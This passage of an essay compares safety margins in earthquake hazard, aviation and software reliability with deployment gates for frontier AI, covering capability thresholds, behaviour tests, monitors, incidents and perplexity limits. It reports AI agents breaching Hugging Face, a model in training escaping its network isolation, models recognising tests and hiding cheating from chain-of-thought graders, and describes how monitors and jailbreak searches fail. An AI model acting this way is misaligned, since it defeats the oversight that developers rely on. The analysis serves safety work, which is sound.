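*Role of critical stress in quantifying the magnitude of fluid-injection triggered earthquakes*, by Yu, Eijsink and colleagues, falls between the two. Drawing on laboratory experiments, it multiplies McGarr's limit by *c*/(1 − *c*), where *c* measures how close the fault already is to slipping. The limit is unchanged at *c* = 0.5, nine times higher at 0.9 and 99 times higher at 0.99, and it grows without bound as *c* approaches 1. The formula allows an earthquake like Pohang's only if the fault was extremely close to slipping, and operators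 often lack detailed measurements of the stress at their sites.

Verdon and Bommer think that assuming every well could cause the largest natural earthquake in its region would often greatly exaggerate the risk, because a rupture that starts near a shallow well would have to spread mainly downwards, which rarely happens. At Groningen, a European hazard model used maximum magnitudes of at least 6.5, while studies of the field itself proposed 4.0 to 4.5. An expert panel gave a probability of almost 75% that the maximum was no more than 1.5 magnitude units above the largest earthquake so far.

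An operator can still choose a red level without settling this dispute. If *b* is 1 and the aim is to avoid earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more, a ceiling at magnitude 6 removes only one in 100 of them, so it hardly changes the chance of reaching magnitude 4. The ceiling affects the average damage much more, since raising it from 5 to 7 multiplies the average energy released by about ten.

The red level therefore controls how often an earthquake exceeds the tolerable size, but not how much damage such an earthquake does. To limit the damage, operators have to reduce exposure, for example by drilling further from cities or by strengthening the weakest buildings before operations begin.

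## What can be measured before an AI system is deployed?

AI developers have no warning sign as well tested as small earthquakes, which are useful because they follow the same statistical law as large ones. Developers therefore watch several kinds of signs, including what a model can do, how it tends to behave, how well its safeguards hold and what has already gone wrong. A sign is useful for a deployment gate only if it changes before the failure and the developer has decided in advance how to respond.

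### Dangerous capabilities

Company rules rely mainly on tests of dangerous capabilities. In a capture-the-flag exercise, for example, a model tries to break into a practice computer system and retrieve hidden text, and testers record how often it succeeds. The score should rise before the model, or a criminal using it, can attack well-defended systems.

Scores on capability tests can rise very fast. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on a cybersecurity exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. If a rule had required extra care at 50%, OpenAI's models would have gone from well below that threshold to well above it in three months. OpenAI decided to plan as if each new model could reach its High level for cybersecurity.

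A score can also be too low because testers haven't found the best prompts or tools. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European law, therefore treats a one-time result as a lower bound on what the model can do. Some tests are better at ruling out a capability than confirming one. A model that fails an easy practice attack probably can't carry out a hard real one, but succeeding at the practice attack doesn't show that it could break into a bank. OpenAI uses expert testers and outside evaluations to help settle such cases.

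The case for using a model's capabilities to judge its risk is mostly logical, since a model can't do harm that requires a skill it lacks. That is a good reason to approve weak models. Capabilities are less helpful for judging strong models, because harm also depends on who uses them and what they can access. OpenAI had not placed any model at its highest cyber level when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Astra, which OpenAI later thought might reach that level, was not involved, according to the company's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

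### From capability to required action

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the High threshold if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do this by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or the "discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities".

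A model is Critical if, with tools but no human help, it can produce "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many of the well-protected systems that society relies on. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. A model is also Critical if it can carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a broad goal.

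OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for a model rated High in cyber capability. Safeguards against misuse must be in place before external release, and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal deployment. If a model is rated Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate. This version of the framework dates from April 2025, and OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise it.

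Other companies plan different responses to similar signs. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3, September 2025) sets "critical capability levels" and uses early-warning tests to detect when a model is nearing one. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025) starts from catastrophic outcomes and works back to what a model would have to contribute to them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026) relies heavily on published risk reports and a roadmap of safety work.

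| Rules | Sign | Main action |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model amplifies an existing route to severe harm | Add safeguards before deployment |
| OpenAI, Critical | The model opens a new route to severe harm | Halt development until a standard for safeguards exists |
| Google DeepMind | Tests suggest that a critical capability level is near | Prepare a response, and review a safety case before release |
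| Meta, High | The model gives significant help towards a catastrophic scenario | Withhold release until safeguards reduce the risk |
| Meta, Critical | The model would uniquely enable such a scenario | Stop development |
| Anthropic, AI research | AI doubles the pace of progress, or the company expects it to | Carry out planned security and alignment work, and report on it |

Each company decided how much ability is too much, and also judged severity when it chose which capabilities to list. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it meets five criteria. The capability must be measurable and have a plausible route to harm. That harm must be severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

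Companies differ on whether persuasion has a capability threshold. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) leaves persuasion to other policies, such as limits on political campaigning, so no persuasion score can trigger a High or Critical rating. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework gives harmful manipulation its own critical capability level. OpenAI's document for regulators also includes manipulation, but treats the rules for it as exploratory. The same test results for a very persuasive model could therefore count towards a threshold at one company but not at another.

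OpenAI's two documents also define severity differently. The document for regulators covers a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. That dollar figure is less than a hundredth of the damage in the other document's definition, yet the upper two cyber tiers in the regulators' document repeat the other's High and Critical descriptions almost word for word. If OpenAI had calculated the capability levels from the harm, the smaller harm should have produced lower levels. It seems more likely that experts chose recognisable levels of skill and judged them dangerous enough for both purposes.

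The requirement for a plausible route to harm leaves out failures that nobody has imagined. But it did not exclude the July breach, because the *Preparedness Framework* had already warned that an autonomous model with strong cyber skills might bypass sandboxes and monitoring. The framework could not predict when a model would do so.

### Precursory capabilities

A developer can get an earlier warning of a dangerous capability by dividing it into the simpler capabilities it depends on. Matteo Pistillo and Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, proposed this in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024). They call the simpler ones precursory capabilities and place them in zones by how close they are to a "red line", the final capability that nobody should reach without protection. As a model moves through the zones, its developer would share more information with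 government AI safety institutes, and the institutes would protect that information more tightly.

Suppose an attack has five necessary steps, such as finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it and avoiding detection. If a model's chance of success is the same at each step and the steps are independent, its chance of completing the attack is that figure multiplied by itself five times:

| Success at each step | Success at the whole attack |
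|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 95% | 77% |

Testing only the complete attack reveals almost nothing until the model is already good at every step. Testing the steps separately reveals the model's progress much sooner, but it misses a model that finds a route with fewer steps, just as tests in monkeys missed the effect of the drug TGN1412 on people.

Companies have defined research ability more carefully than any other precursor, because a model that speeds up AI research could bring every other dangerous capability closer. A model reaches OpenAI's High level for self-improvement if its effect is equivalent to giving each OpenAI researcher a good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Either of two indicators is enough for the Critical level. The leading indicator is an AI agent better than human research scientists. The lagging indicator is a new generation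 of models arriving in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. By the time a developer sees the lagging indicator, much of the faster research has already happened.

Anthropic tries to avoid this delay by counting expected as well as observed acceleration. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes a threshold at which one year brings as much progress as two years at the earlier pace. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, so a company that merely hired more staff would not meet the threshold. The trend must also seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration. Alternatively, the threshold is met if a model replaces all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

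On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a filing for investors that it had met the threshold for faster progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Anthropic's August risk report had put the acceleration below a factor of 2. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97. At that rate, one year brings 23.6 months of progress at the earlier pace instead of the 24 required, a difference too small to matter for safety.

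A developer that acts on a forecast can close a gate before the dangerous model exists, instead of waiting for results. But outsiders can't easily check a forecast, and Zinner points out that Anthropic did not publish which models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected. The policy also leaves the company much freedom in how to respond. Anthropic plans to record critical development work and search those records for dangerous behaviour by people or models, but it treats some stricter measures as recommendations for the whole industry.

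### Behaviour tests

A capable model may still behave well, so developers also test how it acts when it has a chance to misbehave. They might give it a task that would be easier if it exceeded its permissions, or a scoring system it could trick, and record what it does. These tests cover failures that can happen without a malicious user, such as deception or unauthorised access.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company used smaller training runs to study model behaviour before its largest planned run. These runs used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. This is similar to adding fuel to a reactor in small steps, but a larger run may not follow the trend seen in the smaller ones.

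An AI system that commits no violations in 1,000 independent trials could still have a true violation rate as high as about 0.3%. At a million tasks a day, that rate would mean about 3,000 violations daily. To lower the limit to one in a million, testers would need about three million trials without a violation, and the trials would have to resemble real use.

The last condition is hard to meet if models recognise when they are being tested. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines recommend tracking this recognition and setting levels at which it would block progress. In the OpenAI study of metagaming described earlier, models with better scores tended to behave better in real use, which is the most direct evidence here that the tests are still useful.

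Outside evaluators can reduce the risk that a company tests only for problems it already knows about. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes agreements under which Apollo Research will examine whether OpenAI's models could work covertly against their developers and whether safeguards would detect this. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own behaviour tests.

### Safeguards and monitorability

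*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) connects measures of danger with measures of protection. A key risk indicator, such as a model's score on practice attacks, tracks a source of danger. A key control indicator tracks how well safeguards work. When the risk indicator crosses a threshold, the control indicator must meet its own threshold before work continues.

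Suppose a developer requires its monitor to detect 99% of planted attacks once a model succeeds in at least 40% of practice attacks. If a model succeeds in 45% and the monitor detects only 97%, the developer delays deployment. It can end the delay by improving the monitor until it detects 99%.

Campos and colleagues want developers to start from an acceptable level of risk and derive both thresholds from it, which requires an estimate of severity. A company that can't estimate severity can still pair the two thresholds, but it has to choose them by judgement. OpenAI adopted a simple version in August 2026. It required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as one called Sol. For Astra, it also required monitoring of all other tool use.

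Testers measure how strong a safeguard is by trying to defeat it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes an automated system that searches for jailbreaks, ways to get past a model's protections. Anthropic ran the system against its safeguards on biological weapons and compared the results with those of its bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding jailbreaks. The goal was for the system to match or exceed all the participants' combined findings, and the company declared the goal met in October.

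Beating the bounty hunters shows that the automated search is good, but the deployment decision also requires an estimate of how many jailbreaks both searches missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from the overlap between two catches, and the same method could help here. Suppose the automated system finds 40 jailbreaks and the hunters find 30, with 24 in common. The system found 80% of the hunters' jailbreaks. If it also found 80% of all jailbreaks, there are about 50 in total, and the two searches together missed about four. The true total is probably higher, because both searches tend to find the easy ones.

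Developers can also measure how quickly they respond to problems. In August OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff then had 30 minutes to show that the alert was false before they were expected to pause the activity. By November the company could stop further output within 35 seconds of a command, according to ITHome. If the August limits still applied, almost all the delay would come before anyone gave the command. In its September guidelines, OpenAI recommends alerts that can pause a run automatically, which seems more useful than a faster switch.

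These measurements all depend on monitorability. In OpenAI's example, a model that mentions its plan to cheat in its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before acting, is easier to monitor than one that cheats without mentioning it. Low monitorability lets misconduct continue unseen and makes every other test harder to trust, although it doesn't in itself make misconduct more likely.

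A developer could measure a monitor's detection rate by planting known violations and counting how many it catches. OpenAI monitors in stages, with fast detectors that inspect a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough systems. If the detectors catch 95% of violations and the later stages recognise 95% of those, the whole system catches about 90%. Improving the later stages can't raise that figure above 95%, because the detectors never pass on the other 5%.

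Training can also make a model's chain of thought a less reliable sign of cheating. If an automated grader reads the chain of thought and penalizes plans to cheat, the model may learn to omit the plans and still cheat. OpenAI's September guidelines therefore recommend hiding the chain of thought from graders. That should help, but the company also reports that its models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable.

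### Incidents and near misses

Incidents are direct evidence that a failure is possible under real conditions, so there is no need to infer this from a proxy. Near misses are also direct evidence when one safeguard fails and another prevents serious harm. In September 2026, for example, a model in training used a faulty network setting to get limited access to the internet despite its isolation, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

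Inferring a larger danger from the number of incidents is much harder. In a lawsuit that ITPro describes, California's attorney general counted 80 incidents at OpenAI as showing a "loss of control". Eighty in 1,000 training runs would be far more alarming than 80 in 10 million. The count also rises when a company monitors more of its systems, even if its models behave as before.

Developers could record incidents per million monitored actions, keeping the definition of an incident fixed so that rates can be compared over time. Seismologists can use the Gutenberg-Richter law to estimate the frequency of large earthquakes from that of small ones, but developers have no equivalent for AI incidents. The cause of an incident is therefore more useful than the total number when deciding whether to deploy. If one system escapes through a boundary that was thought to be secure, that is a good reason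 to hold back every system that relies on the same boundary.

### A limit based on perplexity

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki suggests that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, which don't require anyone to list the dangers first. Developers would not cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

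Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. During pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Testers then show it text kept out of its training and record the probability *q* it gave to each token that actually came next. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln *q*, and perplexity is *e* raised to that average. The value of −ln *q* is 0.69 for a token the model gave a 50% chance and 4.6 for one it gave a 1% chance, so lower perplexity means better prediction.

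Taking the figures as natural logarithms, they translate into the following typical probabilities (geometric means):

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 and fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 and useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | New capabilities that he can't specify |

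The effect of these small steps compounds over a passage. A model at 0.76 gives a typical 100-token stretch about 10 billion times the probability that a model at 0.99 does.

The proposal suits a gate for failures of unknown severity because developers could agree to stop at 0.70 without knowing what a model would be able to do at that level. It also avoids a difficulty in Anthropic's research threshold, since nobody has to work out how much of the progress came from AI. Pachocki thinks AI could produce a sudden run of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and these would show up as lower perplexity whether people or AI had made them. A limit on computing power would miss methods that produce a better model from the same amount of computing.

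Nobody knows at what perplexity a model becomes dangerous. Reactor operators know that inverse multiplication reaches zero when the reactor becomes critical, whereas Pachocki acknowledges that nobody could have known beforehand which capabilities would appear at which perplexity. A limit of 0.70 would stop developers before they reached unexplored levels, but it would not show that 0.71 is safe.

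Equal reductions in log-perplexity may not be equal improvements either. Some text is inherently unpredictable, so log-perplexity has a floor above zero, and nobody knows where it is. Going from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the remaining avoidable error if the floor is 0.60, but only 17% if it is 0.30. Pachocki expects small gains near the floor to bring larger jumps in intelligence, so successive limits would probably have to get closer together.

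Log-perplexity is hard to compare across companies because they use different test texts and divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model divides a 1,000-byte passage into 250 tokens and has a log-perplexity of 0.80 per token, while another divides it into 200 tokens and has 1.00. Both total 200, so they predict the passage equally well, although the first appears better. Dividing the total by the number of bytes gives both models the same score, 0.20. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, quotes Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, suggesting such a measure.

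Even with a common measure, companies have to test their models on the same text to compare them. Microsoft could report 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, only because OpenAI let it use the same test and it already used the same tokens. Infocom reports that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures because they come from its private code. Publishing the test would let other companies use it, but they could also train on it and raise their scores without improving their models. An independent evaluator could keep a private test and run it at every company.

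The more serious objection is that perplexity misses gains from later training. Pachocki himself notes that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart, and that OpenAI's progress in that time came largely from reasoning and other later training. A gate based only on perplexity would have detected little of that progress.

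Lower perplexity doesn't guarantee more correct answers, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows. Suppose two models answer ten yes-or-no questions. The first gives the correct answer a probability of 60% on eight questions and 40% on two. The second gives it 99% on seven and 40% on three. The second model has much lower perplexity because it assigns higher probabilities to the answers it gets right, but it gets seven right instead of eight. This matters more for choosing between two similar models than for setting a broad limit on progress.

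OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, combines perplexity with other evaluations. It proposes a series of thresholds and would have developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. To pass the first, they would mainly have to show that they can monitor their models. That is a sensible first requirement when nobody knows which failure to expect, because good monitoring may detect behaviour that no test designer thought of. Monitoring would not help against harm that happens faster than staff can respond.

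The proposal is not yet a usable gate. Pachocki set no first limit or date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, but he did not specify how reliably it would have to work or who would check it. Developers could use perplexity sooner to trigger extra capability and behaviour tests, since they would not have to agree on which value is dangerous.

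## How wide should the safety margin be?

A developer that has chosen what to measure must still decide how large a margin to leave before the danger point. Aircraft designers have used a standard margin, called the factor of safety, since the 1930s. They work out the largest load the structure should meet in service, known as the limit load, and make the structure strong enough to carry 1.5 times that load. A wing with a limit load of 100 tonnes must hold 150 tonnes without breaking.

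### What the factor of 1.5 covers

The figure of 1.5 came from experience. *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft* (Zipay, Modlin and Larsen) reports that the nominal factor was 2 in the early 1920s, when designers couldn't predict loads accurately. The US Air Corps introduced 1.5 in 1930, at first only for tails, when aircraft of about that strength were already flying safely.

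The factor leaves room for loads above the limit, for the bending they cause, and for parts slightly thinner than the stress analysis assumed. Zipay and colleagues emphasize that it doesn't cover mistakes in the analysis, bad design, variable materials or faulty manufacturing, which engineers have to control separately. In 1985 a Boeing 747SP fell about 30,000 feet in under two and a half minutes, with forces of up to 5g, and the crew recovered control. But the factor can be too small. In 1966 a Boeing 707 broke up over Japan in turbulence well above its design limit.

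The method works only if engineers know the load. The American rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), applies the factor to a "prescribed limit load". Manufacturers must check their load calculations against flight measurements unless they can show the calculations are reliable. NASA's *Structural Design and Test Factors of Safety for Spaceflight Hardware* (2022) likewise requires well-defined limit loads. For small aircraft, the rules in the eCFR add a special factor for any part whose critical design value is uncertain.

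A safety factor of 1.5 protects well when the distribution of loads has a thin tail, but poorly when the tail is heavy. Zipay and colleagues illustrate the factor's effect with normally distributed loads. If designers set the limit load at three standard deviations, a load has about a one-in-740 chance of exceeding it, and only about one in 400 of those excessive loads would also exceed 1.5 times the limit. If loads instead followed a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1, two in three of the loads above the limit would also exceed 1.5 times the limit.

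Safety margins are also harder to apply to software. A beam that holds 150 tonnes will also hold 100, but a program that passes a hard test can still fail an easy one. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that over-engineering relies on continuous behaviour and an identifiable source of stress, and that software normally has neither. Software fails on particular combinations of events. A very large safety factor does not help if it is applied to the wrong quantity, as happened with the 500-fold dose reduction in the TGN1412 trial.

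### What an AI margin has to cover

An AI developer has no equivalent of the limit load. It has a test score and a threshold, and the model may be much more capable in use than its score indicates.

Besides missing the best prompts or tools, testers may allow too few attempts. Suppose a model succeeds at a practice attack 20% of the time. Testers who allow one attempt have a 20% chance of seeing it succeed, but a criminal who makes ten independent attempts has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

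A model's abilities also grow after the test. The developer keeps training it, and outsiders build new tools around it once they have access. Customers may fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples), which can add skills or weaken its refusals. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), the developer can't reverse any of these changes.

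Finally, the score contains sampling error. A model that solves 40 of 100 tasks could plausibly have a true success rate from 30% to 50%. If it solves 160 of 400, the range narrows to about 35% to 45%. Adding tasks doesn't fix the other problems, though. If testers use a poor prompt, the range will narrow around the wrong figure.

### Margins on paper

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, defined its safety margin in numbers. The company planned to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that also counts improvements in method, and every three months to catch progress in fine-tuning and tools. It aimed to design tests that would trigger at a sixth of the effective compute at which it expected the dangerous ability to appear.

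A model that narrowly avoided the trigger at one test could have almost four times the effective compute by the next. That would use up a factor of four from the sixfold margin and leave a factor of 1.5 for the time the tests took and for every other error. The aircraft factor is also 1.5, by coincidence, but much less evidence supports it here. Staff could calculate effective compute accurately enough to run the schedule, but they didn't know how ability would change as compute rose sixfold.

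The second version of the policy, in October 2024, kept the fourfold trigger but lengthened the interval for fine-tuning and similar progress to six months. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this scheme with its current risk reports and roadmap. The change gives the company more room for judgement but leaves outsiders without a simple number to check.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires a safety margin but doesn't specify its size. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies can either follow the Code or show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act. The Commission has had the power to enforce the underlying rules since 2 August 2026.

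Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies that sign the Code define measurable risk tiers based mainly on what a model can do. At least one tier must be above the model's current level. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must include a safety margin that allows for three kinds of uncertainty:

| Uncertainty | Example in the Code |
|---|---|
| The source of the risk | The model becomes more capable after the assessment |
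| The assessment | Tests fail to bring out an ability, or similar assessments have been inaccurate |
| The safeguards | Someone circumvents, disables or subverts them |

Companies must explain their margins to the EU's AI Office and describe the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate their reasoning. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have reached so far. The margin has to cover time as well as ability, because companies must act before proceeding if a risk is acceptable now but will foreseeably become unacceptable soon.

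The Code requires only that the margin be "appropriate", so a company could defend almost any size. The reference to past accuracy could make this more demanding. Suppose a developer takes its last ten models and compares each one's first score with the best score anyone got from it in the next six months. If the later score was at most 1.4 times the first for nine models and twice the first for the tenth, a margin of 1.4 would have been too small for one of the ten. Ten models would be a small sample, but using it would be better than choosing a margin because it sounds cautious. Verdon and Bommer used a similar method for earthquakes, basing their recommended gap on 35 earlier cases.

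### Allowing for growth

The margin for growth is easier to calculate. Suppose that the measured ability doubles every *d* months, and that the next test and the safeguards together take *t* months. To keep the ability below the danger level until the safeguards are ready, the rule must trigger at this fraction of that level:

2^(−*t*/*d*)

If the ability doubles every four months and the test and safeguards take four months, the stop must sit at half the danger level. Other combinations give very different results:

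| Doubling time | Stop if they take 2 months | Stop if they take 4 months | Stop if they take 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| 4 months | 71% | 50% | 25% |
| 8 months | 84% | 71% | 50% |

This assumes that the ability keeps growing until the safeguards are in place. If the developer can freeze the model as soon as a test triggers the rule, the margin only has to cover growth during the wait for that test. If the wait and the work on safeguards each take two months, the stopping point could then rise from 50% to 71%. But freezing training doesn't prevent users from building better tools around a model that is already available.

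The calculation also needs a scale on which doubling is meaningful. The length of task that a model can complete is one possibility, but a percentage score won't work because it can't rise above 100%. OpenAI's cybersecurity scores rose from 27% to 76% in three months, which amounts to doubling every two months. Measured as odds of success (successes divided by failures), the same results amount to doubling about every month. With a four-month delay, the stop would be at a quarter of the danger level on the percentage scale and about a sixteenth on the odds scale.

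Ordinary measurement error can have a similar effect. Suppose a model's true ability doubles between two tests four months apart, but each measurement may be up to 20% too high or too low. The measured growth could then be anywhere from a factor of 1.33 to a factor of 3, which implies a doubling time between 9.6 and 2.5 months. For a four-month delay, the developer would set the stop anywhere from 75% down to 33% of the danger level. More tests would narrow the range, but new methods can change the trend before the developer has run enough tests.

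Planning for the fastest plausible growth is safer than planning for the best estimate. If a developer expects a doubling time of four months and stops at 50% of the danger level, but the true time is two months, the model will reach twice the danger level before the safeguards are ready. If the developer expects two months and the true time is four, it will stop four months earlier than necessary. Stopping early may well be expensive, but it doesn't cause the failure that the gate exists to prevent.

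None of this shows where the danger level is. If the estimate is ten times the actual danger level, stopping at half the estimate still means stopping at five times the actual level.

### What a clean test can show

Behaviour tests need a different calculation, because developers want to know how often a model will fail. Butler and Finelli use a standard formula in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a system fails each trial independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one failure in *n* trials is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

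A system that fails in 0.99% of trials has a 95% chance of failing at least once in 300 trials, and a system with a higher failure rate has a greater chance. If staff see no failures in 300 trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 1%. For *n* trials without a failure, the bound is roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 1,000 such trials, it is about 0.3%.

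At a million sessions a day, a 1% upper bound on the failure rate still allows 10,000 failures a day. A system that failed about 2,300 times a day at that volume would have a 50% chance of completing all 300 trials without a failure.

A single failure raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%, and testers would then need about 470 trials in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 1%. If they fix the fault, they can't count the earlier trials, because the repair could have introduced a new fault.

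The trials also have to be independent. Suppose testers write 30 scenarios and make ten slightly different versions of each. If a model always passes all ten versions or fails all ten, the 300 trials count as only 30, and the upper bound is 9.5%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines this problem and applies its methods to driverless cars, whose software relies on machine learning and can't be expected to be free of faults. It takes one failure in 100 million miles as the benchmark for an average human driver. By the rule of three, cars would have to cover 300 million independent miles without a failure to show that they meet it.

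### Why testing can't establish very low failure rates

Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a flight system whose chance of failing on a ten-hour mission must be no more than one in a billion. Engineers testing one copy continuously would wait an average of 1.1 million years for a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait an average of 114 years.

Fixing faults as they appear doesn't make the method practical. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from a program whose failure rate had fallen as researchers removed its faults. To meet a similar requirement, engineers would have to remove 23 faults, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. Its mean time to failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold, from 6,380 to 74,364.

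Engineers can't safely multiply the failure rates of redundant programs, because the programs may fail on the same inputs. Suppose three programs each fail on one input in a million and the system takes a majority vote. If the failures were independent, the vote would be wrong about three times in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. An AI developer that uses several monitors can expect the same problem, especially if the monitors are all based on one model.

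The exception is a system that can be tested much faster than it receives inputs in use. If it receives one input a day and each takes a tenth of a second to test, engineers can check the one-in-a-billion requirement in about 16 months. AI developers can sometimes speed up testing by running many simulated tasks at once, but they still have to decide whether the model behaved properly in each one, which may take far longer than running the task.

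Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer with no prior opinion should believe. After *t* hours without failure, that observer should give the system a 50% chance of running another *t* hours without failure. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of surviving 9,000 more is only 10%. A record of good earlier products doesn't add much. If ten products built by one method have all met their targets, the chance that the next one will is 11 in 12, assuming it is similar to the others.

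*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that strong prior confidence could reduce the failure-free testing a driverless car needs to a feasible amount. But that confidence also needs evidence, and Littlewood and Strigini thought software engineers rarely had enough.

### Replies from software engineering

Two decades later, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) still thought their basic argument was valid. Cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but this left doubts about whether the simulator was realistic and whether it judged the test results correctly. Littlewood and Strigini also denied having set a universal limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. What engineers can show depends on the system and on the evidence they can collect.

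Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, points out that aircraft are much safer than testing alone could show. If each of 100 critical systems on an airliner failed catastrophically once in 10,000 hours, about the best rate testing can demonstrate, the world would have about 500,000 fatal airliner accidents a year, but the actual number was about 40 from all causes.

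Bishop thinks engineers should count two things that tests leave out when they estimate accident risk. Pilots and backup systems prevent many failures from becoming accidents, and engineers correct faults after seeing them. If the software has *N* dangerous faults, each failure causes an accident with probability *a*, and engineers successfully fix a fault after a failure with probability *f*, the expected number of accidents over the fleet's lifetime is at most *Na*/*f*.

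His example has one fault. One failure in 1,000 causes an accident, and engineers have a 10% chance of fixing the fault after each failure. They should expect at most ten failures and 0.01 accidents if the airline grounds the fleet during repairs. If aircraft keep flying and each repair takes three months, the expected number of accidents rises to 0.021. Over five years of sales, that is about 1.3 accidents per billion hours, close to the usual target of one.

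This is a good answer where failures are visible and usually harmless. Bishop concedes that early users could face a higher risk and that regulators don't currently accept the argument. The argument is weaker for AI, because retraining a model to stop one kind of misbehaviour isn't much like correcting a line of code and may not remove the cause. And if one failure could be ruinous, a low average risk over the system's lifetime isn't enough.

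A cautious version of the same idea is to expand deployment in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes confidence bootstrapping, a method Bishop and colleagues developed for driverless cars. They base each stage on a conservative estimate of the chance that the cars will operate without failure for a limited period. Safe operation during that stage then supports a larger one.

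Littlewood and Strigini's simpler formula shows how slow this could be without other evidence. After 300 clean sessions, a developer that wants a 90% chance of no failures in the next stage can allow 33 more sessions. At that standard, it would need about 77 stages to reach a total of a million sessions, and the chance of completing them all without a failure is only about 0.03%. The developer should therefore expect failures along the way and keep each stage small enough that it can tolerate one.

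### What a wide margin costs

Zipay and colleagues estimate that lowering the aircraft safety factor from 1.5 to 1.4 would save 4% of structural weight, and lowering it to 1.25 would save 10.5%. They warn that a lower factor would leave aircraft exposed to more of the loads above the limit. But they want engineers to stop adding arbitrary uncertainty factors, because the extra weight is hard to remove later. On the Space Shuttle, removing it cost $50,000 a pound.

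AI developers could make the same mistake by multiplying worst cases. Suppose a rule allows a factor of 2 for growth, 1.5 for abilities that the tests missed and 1.25 for measurement error. The combined factor is 3.75, so the rule triggers a stop at 27% of the danger level. If ability doubles every four months, the stop comes almost eight months before the model would reach the danger level. All three worst cases will rarely occur together, so many of the stops will be false alarms.

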